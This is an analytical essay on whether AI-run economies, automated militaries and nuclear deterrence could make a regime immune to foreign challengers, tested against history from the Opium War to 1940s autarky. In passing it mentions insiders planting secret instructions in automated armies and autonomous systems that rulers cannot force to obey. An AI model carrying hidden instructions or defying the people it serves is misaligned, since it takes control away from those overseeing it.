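# Whether AI-enabled self-sufficiency and deterrence make regimes immune to outside challengers

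## The argument that AI could put a regime beyond outside reach

Foreign powers have ended many governments by invading them, planning or paying for coups, or cutting off their trade. They ended a few others by running richer and more capable countries until the rival's officials stopped believing in their own system. Over the past two decades, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have developed an argument that technology could protect a regime from all of these threats at once. The state they imagine has nuclear weapons that no enemy can destroy in a first strike, an economy run largely by machines, automated armed forces, and computer systems that no enemy can break into.

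The outline of the argument dates from 1945, when George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* foresaw two or three super-states, each self-sufficient, ruled by a self-appointed oligarchy, and unable to conquer the others. Orwell assumed that an empire of that size could supply itself. In recent versions of the argument, self-sufficiency depends on AI, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Because AGI doesn't cover physical work, the economic part of the argument also depends on robots that can do most of it.

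### Regime, state and ruler

A state is a territory with a population and a government, which other countries deal with as a single unit. A regime is the group that governs the state, together with the written and unwritten rules by which it governs. A ruler is whoever currently holds the top post. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), a catalogue of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, uses nearly the same definition of a regime. It counts a regime as ended when the basic rules about who can belong to the leadership group change, even if another dictatorship follows.

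A council of nine generals governs Tarsia, an invented country, and picks one of its members as president. Foreign commandos abduct the president one night, and by noon the other eight generals have sworn in a successor from among themselves. The regime has survived the loss of its ruler, because the same people still command the army, appoint the judges and divide the oil money. If the foreigners had stayed, dissolved the council and held an open election, the regime would have ended, but the state would have continued within the same borders.

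An outside challenger, meaning a foreign state or coalition that could end or change a regime, therefore has to do more than remove one person. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies after the Second World War ended the regime. The average ruler lasted about seven years, half as long as the average regime. Where one strongman controls policy and appointments, rulers and regimes fall at similar rates, but monarchies lose rulers roughly twice as often as they end. A raid that captures a dictator is thus weak evidence that a regime is vulnerable to outsiders, unless the ruling group also loses power.

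### The premises and the conclusion

In full, the argument runs:

1. An outside challenger can end a regime in only three ways: by conquest or overthrow, by economic pressure, or by outperforming it until its own elites give up on it.
2. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike rule out conquest and open attack.
3. An economy that AI and robots largely run can make what the regime needs at home, so economic pressure cannot end it.
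4. AI-driven growth keeps the country from falling so far behind its rivals that its elites lose faith.
5. Automated defence and secure computer networks defeat attacks that are too small or too well hidden to draw a nuclear response.
6. Therefore no outside challenger can end a regime that has all of these protections.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of its premises or show that no real regime could have all four protections at once. The second objection has some force, because a challenger needs only one gap. If a regime had a four-in-five chance of securing each protection, and the chances were independent, it would secure all four only about 41% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, though, because a country far behind in AI would be weak in production, growth and network security together, and perhaps in nuclear deterrence as well.

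### Conquest and overthrow

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, by making its likely losses exceed its gains or making success look doubtful, though the adversary remains physically able to attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. States secure it by hiding, hardening or moving their weapons so that enough would survive to retaliate after a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the weapons before they can be used.

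Compellence is the use of threats to make a state do something, while deterrence aims only to stop it from acting. Demanding that a ruling group give up power is the most extreme form of compellence, since the group may see little left to lose by refusing. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in an interview that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which will take the greater risk. A state will take very large risks when its territory or its regime's survival is threatened. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are still firm limits to what the United States can make Russia do.

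All of this depends on the arsenal surviving. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could threaten that survival. An AI lead is the margin by which one state's AI, and the industry and weapons built with it, exceed a rival's. If the leading state could find all of its rival's submarines and missile launchers, cut the communications used to order retaliation, or shoot down whatever the rival managed to fire, premise 2 would fail.

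A working nuclear deterrent can also fail to protect a country from attacks short of open war. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that a foreign power might take over a country through AI surveillance and propaganda alone. There might then never be a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. Sabotage, assassination and funding for a coup pose a similar problem, because few governments would start a nuclear war over them and a threat to do so would be hard to believe.

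The argument assumes both automated defence and secure networks because an automated army could be turned against its owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in discussing how very rapid AI progress could concentrate power, points out that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of the weapons. Amodei adds that defences against AI-made drones and cyberattacks will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI.

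### Economic pressure

Autarky is an economy's ability to produce what it needs at home, with little or no trade. The argument requires only that a regime could live this way for as long as a blockade or embargo lasted, even if it normally trades. Import substitution means replacing foreign goods with domestic ones. Governments do it either by choice, using tariffs to protect domestic producers, or because sanctions force them to.

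In this argument, AI makes up for the shortage of skilled people. Today's factories still depend on human labour, so adding more machines brings diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what might happen if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all of that labour. Machines would then mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots, and build the next factories, power plants and chips. In one of the paper's toy calculations, a set of automated factories could copy itself in two years at full capacity, and it devotes three quarters of its capacity to doing so. The stock of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

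This would help a regime under embargo a great deal, but it would not make the regime fully self-sufficient. The paper's reasoning about raw materials is that industry has used only a tiny fraction of the planet's accessible iron, copper and silicon, but a single state has only the deposits under its own soil and whatever it has secured elsewhere. The state would also have to acquire the self-copying industry first, and Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. A challenger that controlled those goods could apply pressure before the regime became self-sufficient, so the timing of an embargo matters as much as its size.

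Premise 3 can also be defended on the grounds that AI could reduce a regime's need for supporters. Sanctions seldom threaten a state's existence directly; they hurt people whose support the regime needs, in the hope that those people will force a change. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and clerks, the regime would need fewer supporters and might survive an embargo that left most of its population much poorer. But this defence relies on control over the population, which home production cannot supply.

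One objection is that AI will tie such regimes more closely to the world economy. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the race for scientific and economic leadership draws authoritarian states into global cycles of boom and bust that no regime has been able to escape. A government that relies on growth rather than elections for its legitimacy is then in danger whenever growth fails. The objection is strong against a regime still competing for markets and technology, but much weaker against one that is already self-sufficient. The dispute therefore depends on whether any regime can become self-sufficient.

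### Being outperformed

Outperformance is the least direct of the three routes, because the challenger need not threaten anything. Officials, officers and managers compare their country with a rival and conclude that their own system cannot keep up. Some then try to reform it, and others stop defending it. Insiders end the regime, and the route counts as an outside one only because a foreign country's success prompted them.

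The premise about growth is meant to ensure that the country does not compare badly with others. Amodei thinks that AI may make sustained growth of 10–20% a year possible. At 10% an economy doubles in a little over seven years, which would be a fine record for any government. But if a rival started level and grew at 20%, then after twenty years the first economy would be nearly seven times its original size and the rival's would be almost six times as large as the first. Whether rapid growth is enough therefore depends on whether elites judge their country against its own past or against its neighbours.

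The gap could open faster than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a simple model in which the size of an economy at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*ⁿ, and one country is ahead of another on the same curve by a fixed interval *c*. When *n* is 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by a constant factor. When *n* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises over time, and so does the ratio between the two economies. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2, even though the countries differ only in when they started, not in policy or talent.

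So AI-driven growth protects a regime at or near the front and may expose one that trails. According to the paper, an authoritarian country might be the one in front because it could force a higher savings rate, reinvest more of its output in new factories, and ignore environmental rules. A trailing regime would instead have to stop its people from comparing their country with others. According to a forbidden political treatise in Orwell's later novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the masses never even notice their oppression so long as they have no standards of comparison. Officials who buy foreign machines or read foreign research are harder to keep from making such comparisons.

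### Harder, impossible or permanent

Writers on the subject do not always separate three conclusions that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that these technologies would make a regime harder to overthrow from outside. This conclusion requires each premise to be only partly true, and a sceptic about AI could accept it on the basis of nuclear weapons alone.

A stronger conclusion is that overthrow from outside would be impossible. This requires every premise to hold without exception and the list of three routes to be complete. Deterrence is weak support for this conclusion because it depends on a challenger's decisions, and a reckless government, or one that misread a crisis, could still attack. The conclusion also has to specify a time period, since an arsenal that no one can find this year may be easy to find in twenty years.

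The strongest conclusion is that the regime would be permanent. This is a form of lock-in, which means that a regime or its values are very unlikely ever to change. Lock-in covers both domestic and foreign sources of change, so immunity to foreign powers is only part of it.

A regime that cannot be overthrown from outside is not necessarily permanent, because it can also end from within. Even if Tarsia had submarines, robot factories and a drone fleet that nobody abroad could hack, two of its generals could still arrest the other seven. Orwell's treatise lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: foreign conquest, mass revolt, a strong and discontented middle group, and loss of the group's own confidence and will to govern. Its fictional author considers the super-states unconquerable but still worries about ambitious rivals and doubt within the ruling ranks. Geddes and colleagues sort the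 ends of real autocracies into lost elections, coups, uprisings, insurgencies, foreign invasions and rule changes by the elite. Of these, only invasion must come from abroad. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds value drift, the gradual change in what a regime and its successive leaders believe.

Those who expect lock-in therefore also need premises about control at home. One, from Amodei, is that people without powerful AI of their own would find it very difficult to overthrow rulers who have it, even in a world where several powers balanced one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI supporters could be permanently loyal, and that AI might let a regime store and copy itself much as a religion copies its scriptures. But it also warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, since an insider might plant secret instructions in them. *Algorithmic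 A-Legality* predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it will leave them with autonomous systems that threats cannot force to obey and growing numbers of citizens who have lost their work. Neither view of domestic control settles whether foreigners could end the regime.

### Which premise each period tests

No regime has yet had all the protections at once, so historical cases can test the premises only one or two at a time. The older cases also didn't involve AI. If a country with closed borders failed to feed or arm itself in 1950, premise 3 becomes less plausible, but it could still be true of an economy run by robots.

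| Period | Episode | Premise at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1839–1876 | Foreign powers force China, Japan and Korea open | Growth (4): what happens to a closed country that falls behind |
| 1807–1985 | Governments attempt national self-sufficiency | Home production (3), without AI |
| 1945–2026 | States with nuclear weapons face hostile powers | Nuclear protection (2) |
| 1970–1991 | The Soviet Union declines and ends | Growth (4), and the step from "impossible from outside" to "permanent" |
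| 1976–1994 | Apartheid ends in South Africa | Home production (3), in a state that also had nuclear weapons |
| 1991–2026 | North Korea endures under sanctions | Nuclear protection (2) and home production (3) together |
| 2003–2026 | Foreign powers attack regimes without nuclear weapons | Nuclear protection (2), by comparison, and the difference between ruler and regime |
| 1990–2026 | Autocracies under sanctions replace imports | Home production (3), under pressure |
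| 2018–2026 | States try to replace foreign inputs and markets with the help of AI | Home production (3), with AI |
| 2022–2026 | Armies and network defenders automate | Defence below the nuclear threshold (5) |
| 2006–2026 | Strategists debate whether a technological lead could disarm a nuclear power | Nuclear protection (2), for a regime that has fallen behind (4) |

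## Closed countries forced open, 1839 to 1876

Between 1839 and 1876, foreign navies forced China, Japan and Korea to open ports they had kept closed. All three countries already allowed some foreign trade. Qing China let Western merchants trade at Canton through a guild of licensed Chinese firms. Japan's military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, let Dutch and Chinese merchants trade at Nagasaki, and Korea allowed Japanese traders at Busan. But all three governments kept foreign contact to a minimum. Their countries largely supplied themselves and fell far behind in ships and guns. Their experience is an early test of what happens to a self-sufficient regime that trails its rivals.

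### China in the First Opium War

The war began after Lin Zexu, a Chinese imperial commissioner, seized and destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton in 1839. The fleet Britain sent arrived in June 1840 with 16 warships carrying 540 guns, four armed steamers and some 4,000 fighting men, according to *Hostilities*, an illustrated history of the fighting from MIT Visualizing Cultures. The force later grew to about 12,000 men. The Qing could draw on more than 200,000 troops.

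The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer of 660 tons, joined the fleet in November 1840. Fully loaded, it needed only six feet of water, so it could enter shallows and rivers that larger warships could not. It could also move against wind and tide, and it towed the big sailing warships within range of coastal forts. In its first battle, in January 1841, the British took two forts in an hour. They killed an estimated 500 or more Chinese and had 38 men wounded.

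The Qing had plenty of guns. A month later the British captured about 500 of them in the forts below Canton, with five British men wounded. But British gunners knew much more about where a shot would land. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, their training covered the expansion of gas in the barrel, the gas that leaked past the shot, and wind resistance. Qing gunners had no comparable training.

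Britain won the First Opium War by cutting China's internal trade. In the summer of 1842, five steamers and eleven sailing ships went up the Yangtze and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried southern grain to Beijing (Rüegg 2025, *Naval Technology and the Geopolitics of the Kuroshio Highway*). About 7,000 British troops stormed Zhenjiang, where the canal meets the river. Fewer than 3,000 men defended it, because the Qing had to guard a long coast while the British could choose where to land. Yilibu, the viceroy at Nanjing, compared the region to a throat and reported that the enemy had already stopped shipments of salt and grain. China didn't depend on Britain for food, but a small force could still cut off northern China's supplies.

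An 1847 British report put Britain's combat deaths at 69 and Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000, though other estimates of Chinese losses are less than half as high. Disease was much more dangerous to the British than Chinese weapons were. British hospitals recorded 448 deaths in the second half of 1840 alone.

Britain had demanded payment for the opium, an end to the Canton trading system and the right to occupy an island. China granted all three demands and more in the *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842* (USC US-China Institute). It opened five ports, ceded Hong Kong, ended the guild's monopoly and agreed to pay 21 million dollars, including 12 million for Britain's war costs. British troops kept two island bases until China had paid. MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The First Unequal Treaty* identifies three further concessions as the core of the system that grew from this war. Foreigners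 were exempt from Chinese law, tariffs were fixed at a low level, and each foreign power automatically gained any privilege another won later. The United States and France obtained their own treaties in 1844, and a second war began in 1856.

### Japan and Perry's squadron

Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy reached the entrance to Edo Bay in July 1853. His squadron had two steam frigates and two sloops, with 65 guns and slightly fewer than 1,000 men (Dower, 2008, *Black Ships & Samurai*). He returned early in 1854 with nine ships (three of them steamers), more than 100 guns and about 1,800 men. The guns fired explosive shells, according to DePastino's article for an American veterans' group.

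Japan had no navy that could meet foreign warships. Since the seventeenth century the shogunate had severely restricted shipbuilding and confined Japanese sailors to small coastal craft. Its warriors had not fought a war in more than two centuries. Edo, now Tokyo, had about a million people, and some 7,500 vessels a year sailed its supply routes. Egawa Tarōzaemon, a shogunal official, had warned that foreigners with gunboats could "strangle Edo" by cutting those routes. As in China, the weak point was domestic transport, which self-sufficiency did not protect.

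The Americans asked for humane treatment of shipwrecked sailors, one or two ports where ships could take on coal and provisions, and eventually trade. Perry backed these fairly modest requests with threats. He spoke of gathering 50 or even 100 warships and reminded the Japanese of America's recent victory over Mexico (Dower 2008, *Yokohama Boomtown*).

The shogunate signed a treaty with the United States on 31 March 1854, without a battle. The *Treaty of Peace and Amity* ("The World and Japan" Database) opened Shimoda and Hakodate to American ships, protected castaways, provided for a consul, and entitled the United States to any privilege that Japan later granted to another country. Japan gave up no territory and paid no indemnity. But the 1858 agreement, reproduced in University of Texas at Austin's *The Treaty of Amity and Commerce Between the United States and Japan*, added four more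 ports and allowed Americans to live permanently in the open towns.

### Korea's resistance and the Treaty of Ganghwa

Joseon Korea held out longer. In 1866 France sent seven ships and about 600 men to punish it for executing French missionaries. The troops landed on Ganghwa, an island that guards the approach to Seoul, and faced a Korean force of about 10,000. After nearly six weeks, with three men dead and 35 wounded, the French withdrew.

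That same year Koreans destroyed the *General Sherman*, an American merchant ship whose crew had sailed up a river to demand trade. In 1871 the United States sent five warships to investigate and seek a treaty. Their landing force of about 650 men captured five forts, killed at least 243 defenders and lost three men. Korea still refused to trade, and the Americans left.

The fighting in 1871 was as one-sided as most of the battles in the Opium War, so Korea's technological lag cannot explain why it escaped a treaty. It escaped because neither France nor the United States wanted one enough to send the larger force needed to threaten the Korean government seriously.

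Japan was closer to Korea and more persistent. In 1875 the *Un'yō*, a small Japanese gunboat built in Scotland, fought the Ganghwa forts, and a landing party of 22 men defeated a garrison of about 500. Early the next year the envoy Kuroda Kiyotaka arrived with two warships, three troop transports and a liner. The Japanese set up four Gatling guns, an early type of machine gun, on Ganghwa.

Under the main terms listed in New World Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Ganghwa*, Korea opened Busan, Incheon and Wonsan to trade and exempted Japanese residents from its laws. The treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database also gives Japanese mariners the right to survey the Korean coast. Article I, as printed in the *Directory and Chronicle 1879*, declares Korea an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan, which undercut China's claim to be Korea's overlord.

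Korea is a weaker example of coercion than China or Japan, because it agreed to the treaty only partly under military pressure. Kuroda had fewer warships than the Americans had brought in 1871, and the regent who had led Korea's isolation policy had since lost power. Some of the new officials favoured trade, and the government hoped to import technology for its own defence. Korean historians have traditionally stressed that Japan forced the treaty on Korea. Grishina re-examines this view in *Reevaluating the Circumstances Surrounding the Conclusion of the 1876 Ganghwa Treaty*.

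### How a technological lag invites coercion

Isolation first slowed learning. China had little contact with two centuries of European work on steam power, from the first pumping engines to the locomotive. Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series on the history of technology, describes early Chinese writers who thought that smoke turned the paddle wheels of British ships, or that the hulls contained animal treadmills. Economists have since tried to measure how much income Japan lost through isolation, but it was already obvious in 1853 that isolation had weakened the country militarily.

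A government may then fail to notice how far behind it is. According to Day's *From Fire-Wheel Boats to Cities on the Sea*, no Chinese observer during the Opium War recognised the steamship as a technological breakthrough. Qing officials also misled the emperor. In November 1839 two British frigates defeated 29 Chinese vessels, but Lin's report gave no hint of the loss. The emperor grasped the danger only when the British fleet neared Beijing the following August. Isolation from foreigners was only part of the problem, because officials also had good reason to hide bad news. The emperor dismissed Lin, and later condemned Lin's successor to death before commuting the sentence to banishment.

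Japan's rulers knew their country lagged behind the West but couldn't catch up in time. Dutch traders kept a few scholars informed about Western science, and Manjirō, a shipwrecked fisherman who had lived in Massachusetts, described steamships and railways to officials after returning in 1851. MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The Opium War in Japanese Eyes* (2010) presents illustrated Japanese books from 1849 about China's defeat. Rüegg shows that the shogunate also had more than a month's warning that Perry was coming.

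But people who know about a machine may still be unable to build it well. The domain of Satsuma had a Dutch book on steam engines translated by 1849, but the engine its engineers built from it in 1855 produced two or three horsepower instead of the planned twelve. By contrast, with the help of shipwrecked Russians and a Russian manual, Japanese carpenters built a seagoing schooner in just over 100 days and soon made six more. A schooner is easier to copy than a steam engine, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much practical contact can add to books. Shibukawa Rokuzō, the shogunate's archivist, argued against copying at all, on the grounds that foreigners would have adopted something better by the time Japan caught up.

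Once the military gap was wide enough, a small foreign force could threaten something vital, such as the Grand Canal in China or the sea route to Edo in Japan. Refusing the foreigners' demands then looked more dangerous than accepting them. But giving in could also damage a government by showing its subjects that it could not defend them.

### Why the Tokugawa fell before the Qing

The three regimes survived their first forced treaties for very different lengths of time.

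| Regime | Treaty | End of regime | Years between | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | 1842 | 1912 | 70 | Revolution at home |
| Tokugawa Japan | 1854 | 1868 | 14 | Overthrow by rival domains |
| Joseon Korea | 1876 | 1910 | 34 | Annexation by Japan |

China suffered a much worse defeat than Japan, yet its regime lasted five times as long after its treaty as Japan's did. The best explanation is that Japan's shogunate had organised rivals, regional lords with their own territories, revenues and soldiers. The shogunate needed their help to guard the coast and began paying them for it, which weakened its finances and its authority. Satsuma and Chōshū, two of the domains that competed hardest for new weapons, led the alliance that overthrew it. They could also claim to act for the emperor in Kyoto, whose family had held almost no power for centuries. The new government then began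 an ambitious modernisation programme.

Perry probably hastened the shogunate's fall, but some of its causes were older. *W.L. Clowes on the Anglo-Japanese hostilities of 1863* describes regional lords who were already agitating for the emperor's return to power before the Americans came.

The Qing emperor faced no such rival in 1842. Most Chinese felt little immediate effect from the war, and officials took much of the blame. Near Canton, where village militias had fought the British, local people condemned the imperial army and court appointees for paying the invaders to spare the city. The dynasty later survived the Taiping Rebellion, an enormous civil war that lasted from 1850 to 1864. Humiliation from abroad evidently could not bring down a regime quickly unless a domestic rival was strong enough to exploit it.

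The outsiders also did not try to remove any of these governments when they imposed the first treaties. Britain had reason to keep the Qing in place, since it expected them to pay instalments until 1845 and enforce the new trading rules. The episodes therefore show that outsiders could force concessions from a weak country, but not that they could force its rulers from power.

### The comparison with a modern closed state

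The greatest difference today is that a regime may be able to retaliate against an attacker's homeland. China could not attack London, Japan could not attack Washington, and Korea posed no serious threat to Tokyo, so their enemies risked only the ships and men they sent. A regime with second-strike capability could make a similar expedition far too dangerous, unless its opponent had a large enough AI lead to disarm it first.

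A modern closed state can also follow foreign technology through published research, satellite images and espionage. Japan's experience suggests that this would help less than it seems, especially if AI speeds up growth. When the leading economy grows at 2% a year, an economy five years behind it on the same path is about 9% smaller. At 20% a year, it is about 60% smaller. Shibukawa's worry about copying a moving target would be much more serious with such fast growth than in the age of steam.

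Korea's years of successful resistance are only limited evidence that a closed regime with advanced AI would be safe. France and the United States could leave Korea alone because it threatened neither of them. A closed state with nuclear weapons and advanced AI would be much harder to ignore, and its rivals might look for weak points that they could attack without starting an open war. An economy run by machines would depend on power stations, data centres and the links between them. Even if that economy produced everything it needed at home, it could have a chokepoint, as China did at Zhenjiang.

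## National self-sufficiency projects and what they cost, 1807 to 1985

Isolation left Japan with outdated ships and guns, but how much income it cost the country is harder to measure. Nearly every country trades, so economists can rarely observe what an economy would earn without trade. Two episodes come close to an experiment. The United States stopped most of its foreign trade in December 1807 and resumed it 14 months later, and Japan moved from almost no trade to almost free trade within seven years of opening its ports in 1859.

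### Two natural experiments

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France seized American merchant ships. President Thomas Jefferson responded by asking Congress to ban American ships from sailing to foreign ports, to protect the ships and hurt Britain. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to work out what this embargo cost the United States. The prices of its main exports (cotton, flour, tobacco and rice) fell by about 27% because farmers could no longer sell them abroad. Import prices rose by about a third.

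In 1807 the country earned $90.8 million from exports and shipping and spent $85.1 million on imports for its own use. At embargo prices, the same exports and shipping would have been worth only about $66 million, while the same imports would have cost about $113 million. The $47 million gap is the extra income Americans would have needed to keep consuming as before if their production had also stayed the same. But people adjusted and some imports still arrived, so Irwin subtracts $4.6 million for changes in production and consumption, $7.7 million for tariff revenue, and $1.5 million for the trade imbalance. That leaves a loss of about $33 million, or 4.9% of national income, with a plausible range of 4.2% to 5.5%. The published estimate is well below the 8% in Irwin's 2001 working paper of the same title.

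It is uncertain how far American producers replaced imports. Philadelphia's workshops made more cloth, glass, soap and chemicals. But a national index of industrial output fell by 17%, and the industries in it that competed with imports barely grew. Nearly half of all imports were goods such as sugar, coffee and tea, which East Coast producers could not easily supply.

A loss of about 5% was enough to end Jefferson's embargo. The House of Representatives had approved it by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. New England members of Jefferson's own party had supported it by 19 to 0 and now opposed it by 13 to 1. Britain had not changed its behaviour. An autocracy can ignore angry merchants for longer than an elected Congress can, so the same loss might do much less to change an autocracy's policy.

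*An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) estimates that Japan would have needed at most 8–9% more income in 1851–1853 to afford what trade would have allowed it to consume. Bernhofen and Brown took Japan's actual trade in 1868–1875, scaled it down to match the smaller economy of the early 1850s, and valued it at the prices Japanese buyers had paid before the ports opened. The estimate is the amount by which the value of imports exceeded that of exports at those prices, as a share of national income. It is an upper limit because moving land and workers into silk and tea may have made those goods more expensive to produce.

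Woollens and muskets, which Bernhofen and Brown treat as goods Japan did not make, account for almost two thirds of the total. That share is rough because the prices come partly from a handful of Dutch and Chinese cargoes, and because the calculation counts the exports that paid for these goods in another category. Still, it suggests that a closed country loses most on the few goods it cannot make.

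The estimate also leaves out foreign technology. Japan imported very little machinery in its first 15 years of open trade, so the period is useful for measuring the effect of trade alone. The economist J. Richard Huber had earlier estimated the gain from opening at up to 65%, but he included years when Western technology was arriving and measured urban wages instead of national income. Bernhofen and Brown reject that figure, though they think the long-run effects of trade on growth are probably much larger than the ones they measured. When its ports opened, Japan still spun cotton by hand and made iron in small batches, much as Europeans had in the fifteenth century. A country can therefore lose less than a tenth of its income in any one year and still fall centuries behind in an important industry.

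### The standard formula

Economists now usually estimate the cost of autarky with a formula from Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*. They proved that a large family of trade models, with quite different accounts of why countries trade, all imply the same loss:

loss from autarky = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how sharply imports fall, relative to domestic goods, when trade becomes more expensive. If ε is 5, a 1% rise in trade costs reduces imports by about 5% relative to domestic goods. A high ε means that buyers can easily switch to domestic substitutes. (The 2012 paper treats ε as a negative number, so its exponent has a minus sign.)

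In these models, real income is proportional to λ^(−1/ε), where λ is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods. When imports become cheaper, people buy more of them, λ falls and real income rises. Without trade, λ equals 1. Income without trade is therefore λ^(1/ε) times income with trade, where λ is the share with trade, and the proportional loss is 1 − λ^(1/ε).

*Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) uses 5 as a typical value of ε. With that value, a country that spends 90% of its money on domestic goods would lose about 2% of its income by closing its borders, since 0.9 to the power of one fifth is 0.979. A country that spends only half its money on domestic goods would lose about 13%. If imports are hard to replace and ε is 1, the losses rise to 10% and 50%.

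By this measure, large economies would lose little under autarky. Arkolakis and colleagues calculated that the United States would have lost only 0.7–1.4% of its income in 2000, less than a typical year's growth. This would seem to make premise 3 of the argument for immunity, that economic pressure cannot end a self-sufficient regime, easy to satisfy even without AI.

### Why one missing input can cost far more than its price

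The simple formula treats all imports as equally easy to replace. Suppose a country spends 90% of its money on goods it makes entirely at home and 10% on fuel, of which it produces only 1%. Its overall λ is about 0.9, so the simple formula gives a loss of 2%. A model with separate sectors applies the formula to each sector and weights the results by spending. With ε still at 5, this gives a loss of about 9%. If ε for fuel is 1, the loss is 37%. As domestic fuel production approaches zero, the loss approaches all of national income.

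That last result depends partly on the strong assumption that people keep spending the same share of their income on each sector's goods, however expensive they become. In reality, people might manage without some goods altogether. But the example shows why a small total import bill is poor evidence that a country can do without imports.

Estimated losses grow again when models include intermediate goods, the parts and materials firms buy to make other things. An embargo on steel raises the price of machine tools, which raises the price of everything made with them, including steel. In a one-sector model where these inputs make up half the cost of production, the exponent in the formula doubles, and the loss for a country with λ = 0.9 rises from 2% to about 4%. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's estimates from 2008 data rise steeply as these details are added to their models.

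| Model | Loss for the United States | Average loss for the countries studied |
|---|---|---|
| One sector | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Many sectors | 4.4% | 15.3% |
| Many sectors with intermediate goods | 8.3% | About 27% |

Natural resources could raise the losses further. Fally and Sayre (2018), in *Commodity Trade Matters*, write that raw materials make up only about 16% of world trade but are hard to replace, slow to produce in larger amounts, and very unevenly spread between countries. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, write that this matters little for the United States, which has plenty of its own, and much more for countries that lack them.

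An industry's sales as a share of national income are a good guide to the damage from a small disruption, but can be very misleading for a large one. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares American electricity production with the supermarket chain Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3% of national income, but shoppers could go to other stores if Walmart closed, while most factories would stop without power. As an essential input becomes scarce, its price rises and it takes up a growing share of spending, so each further cut does more harm than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

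A sudden embargo costs more at first than it does after several years, because workers and machines take time to move into new industries. A government that expects an embargo can develop substitutes and build stockpiles beforehand, as Germany tried to do in the 1930s.

### Nazi Germany's Four Year Plan

During the First World War, a British blockade left Germany short of food and raw materials. In August 1936 Adolf Hitler wrote a memorandum demanding that the army be ready for war within four years and the economy fit to support it. Hermann Göring took charge of the resulting Four Year Plan, which aimed to replace as many imports as possible. Hitler intended autarky to be temporary. He wrote in the memorandum that the lasting solution to Germany's shortages was to conquer more land.

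Fuel was the most ambitious part of the plan. Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, which its chemists could turn into petrol by treating it with hydrogen under high pressure. The process used several tonnes of coal for each tonne of petrol, and the plants needed large amounts of scarce steel. This petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol, so producers depended on state support. Hitler had wanted Germany to be self-sufficient in fuel within 18 months, but in 1938 it still imported about 70% of its oil, and synthetic plants supplied only about a fifth.

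The synthetic plants did much better during the war, and by early 1944 they provided more than half of Germany's oil products and over 90% of its aviation fuel. Domestic production protected Germany from a naval blockade, but it concentrated the supply in a few dozen large, fragile sites, which gave Germany's enemies a better target for bombs. Allied bombers began a sustained attack on these sites in May 1944, and by September the output of aviation fuel had almost stopped. Factories were still producing aircraft, but the air force had too little fuel to train pilots or fly many of the new planes.

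Synthetic rubber, known as Buna, was the plan's greatest technical success. It eventually met most of Germany's needs, though heavy tyres still required some natural rubber, which ships smuggled from Asia through the blockade. The plan did less for metals and food. Göring opened a huge steelworks to use low-grade German iron ore, but the country still bought around ten million tonnes of ore a year from Sweden. By the late 1930s farmers supplied a little over 80% of the nation's food, but a much smaller share of its fat.

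Shortages also lowered the quality of the German army. It invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 with more than 600,000 horses because it did not have enough trucks, or enough fuel and rubber to run them.

Germany filled the remaining gaps by trade and then by force. Romania sold it oil, and the Soviet Union supplied oil, grain, manganese and other materials under agreements signed in 1939 and 1940. Germany invaded Norway in 1940 partly to protect its supply of Swedish iron ore. In 1942 it sent an army towards the oilfields of the Caucasus, where it captured one wrecked field at Maikop but never reached the main ones at Baku.

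Scarcity clearly influenced where and when Germany attacked, though historians disagree about how much it hastened the war. Scarcity did not create Hitler's wish for conquest, which he had set out in the 1920s. The regime ended when foreign armies occupied the country in 1945. Without a war, it might have survived its shortages for many years, as it had since 1933, although rearmament was making them steadily worse.

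### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan was in a weaker position. It produced less than a tenth of the oil it used and bought about 80% from the United States, the country its navy most expected to fight. It also depended on foreign scrap iron, rubber and many metals. In 1937 it planned a large synthetic fuel industry like Germany's, but it lacked the equipment and experience to build one. In 1943 its plants produced less than a tenth of their target.

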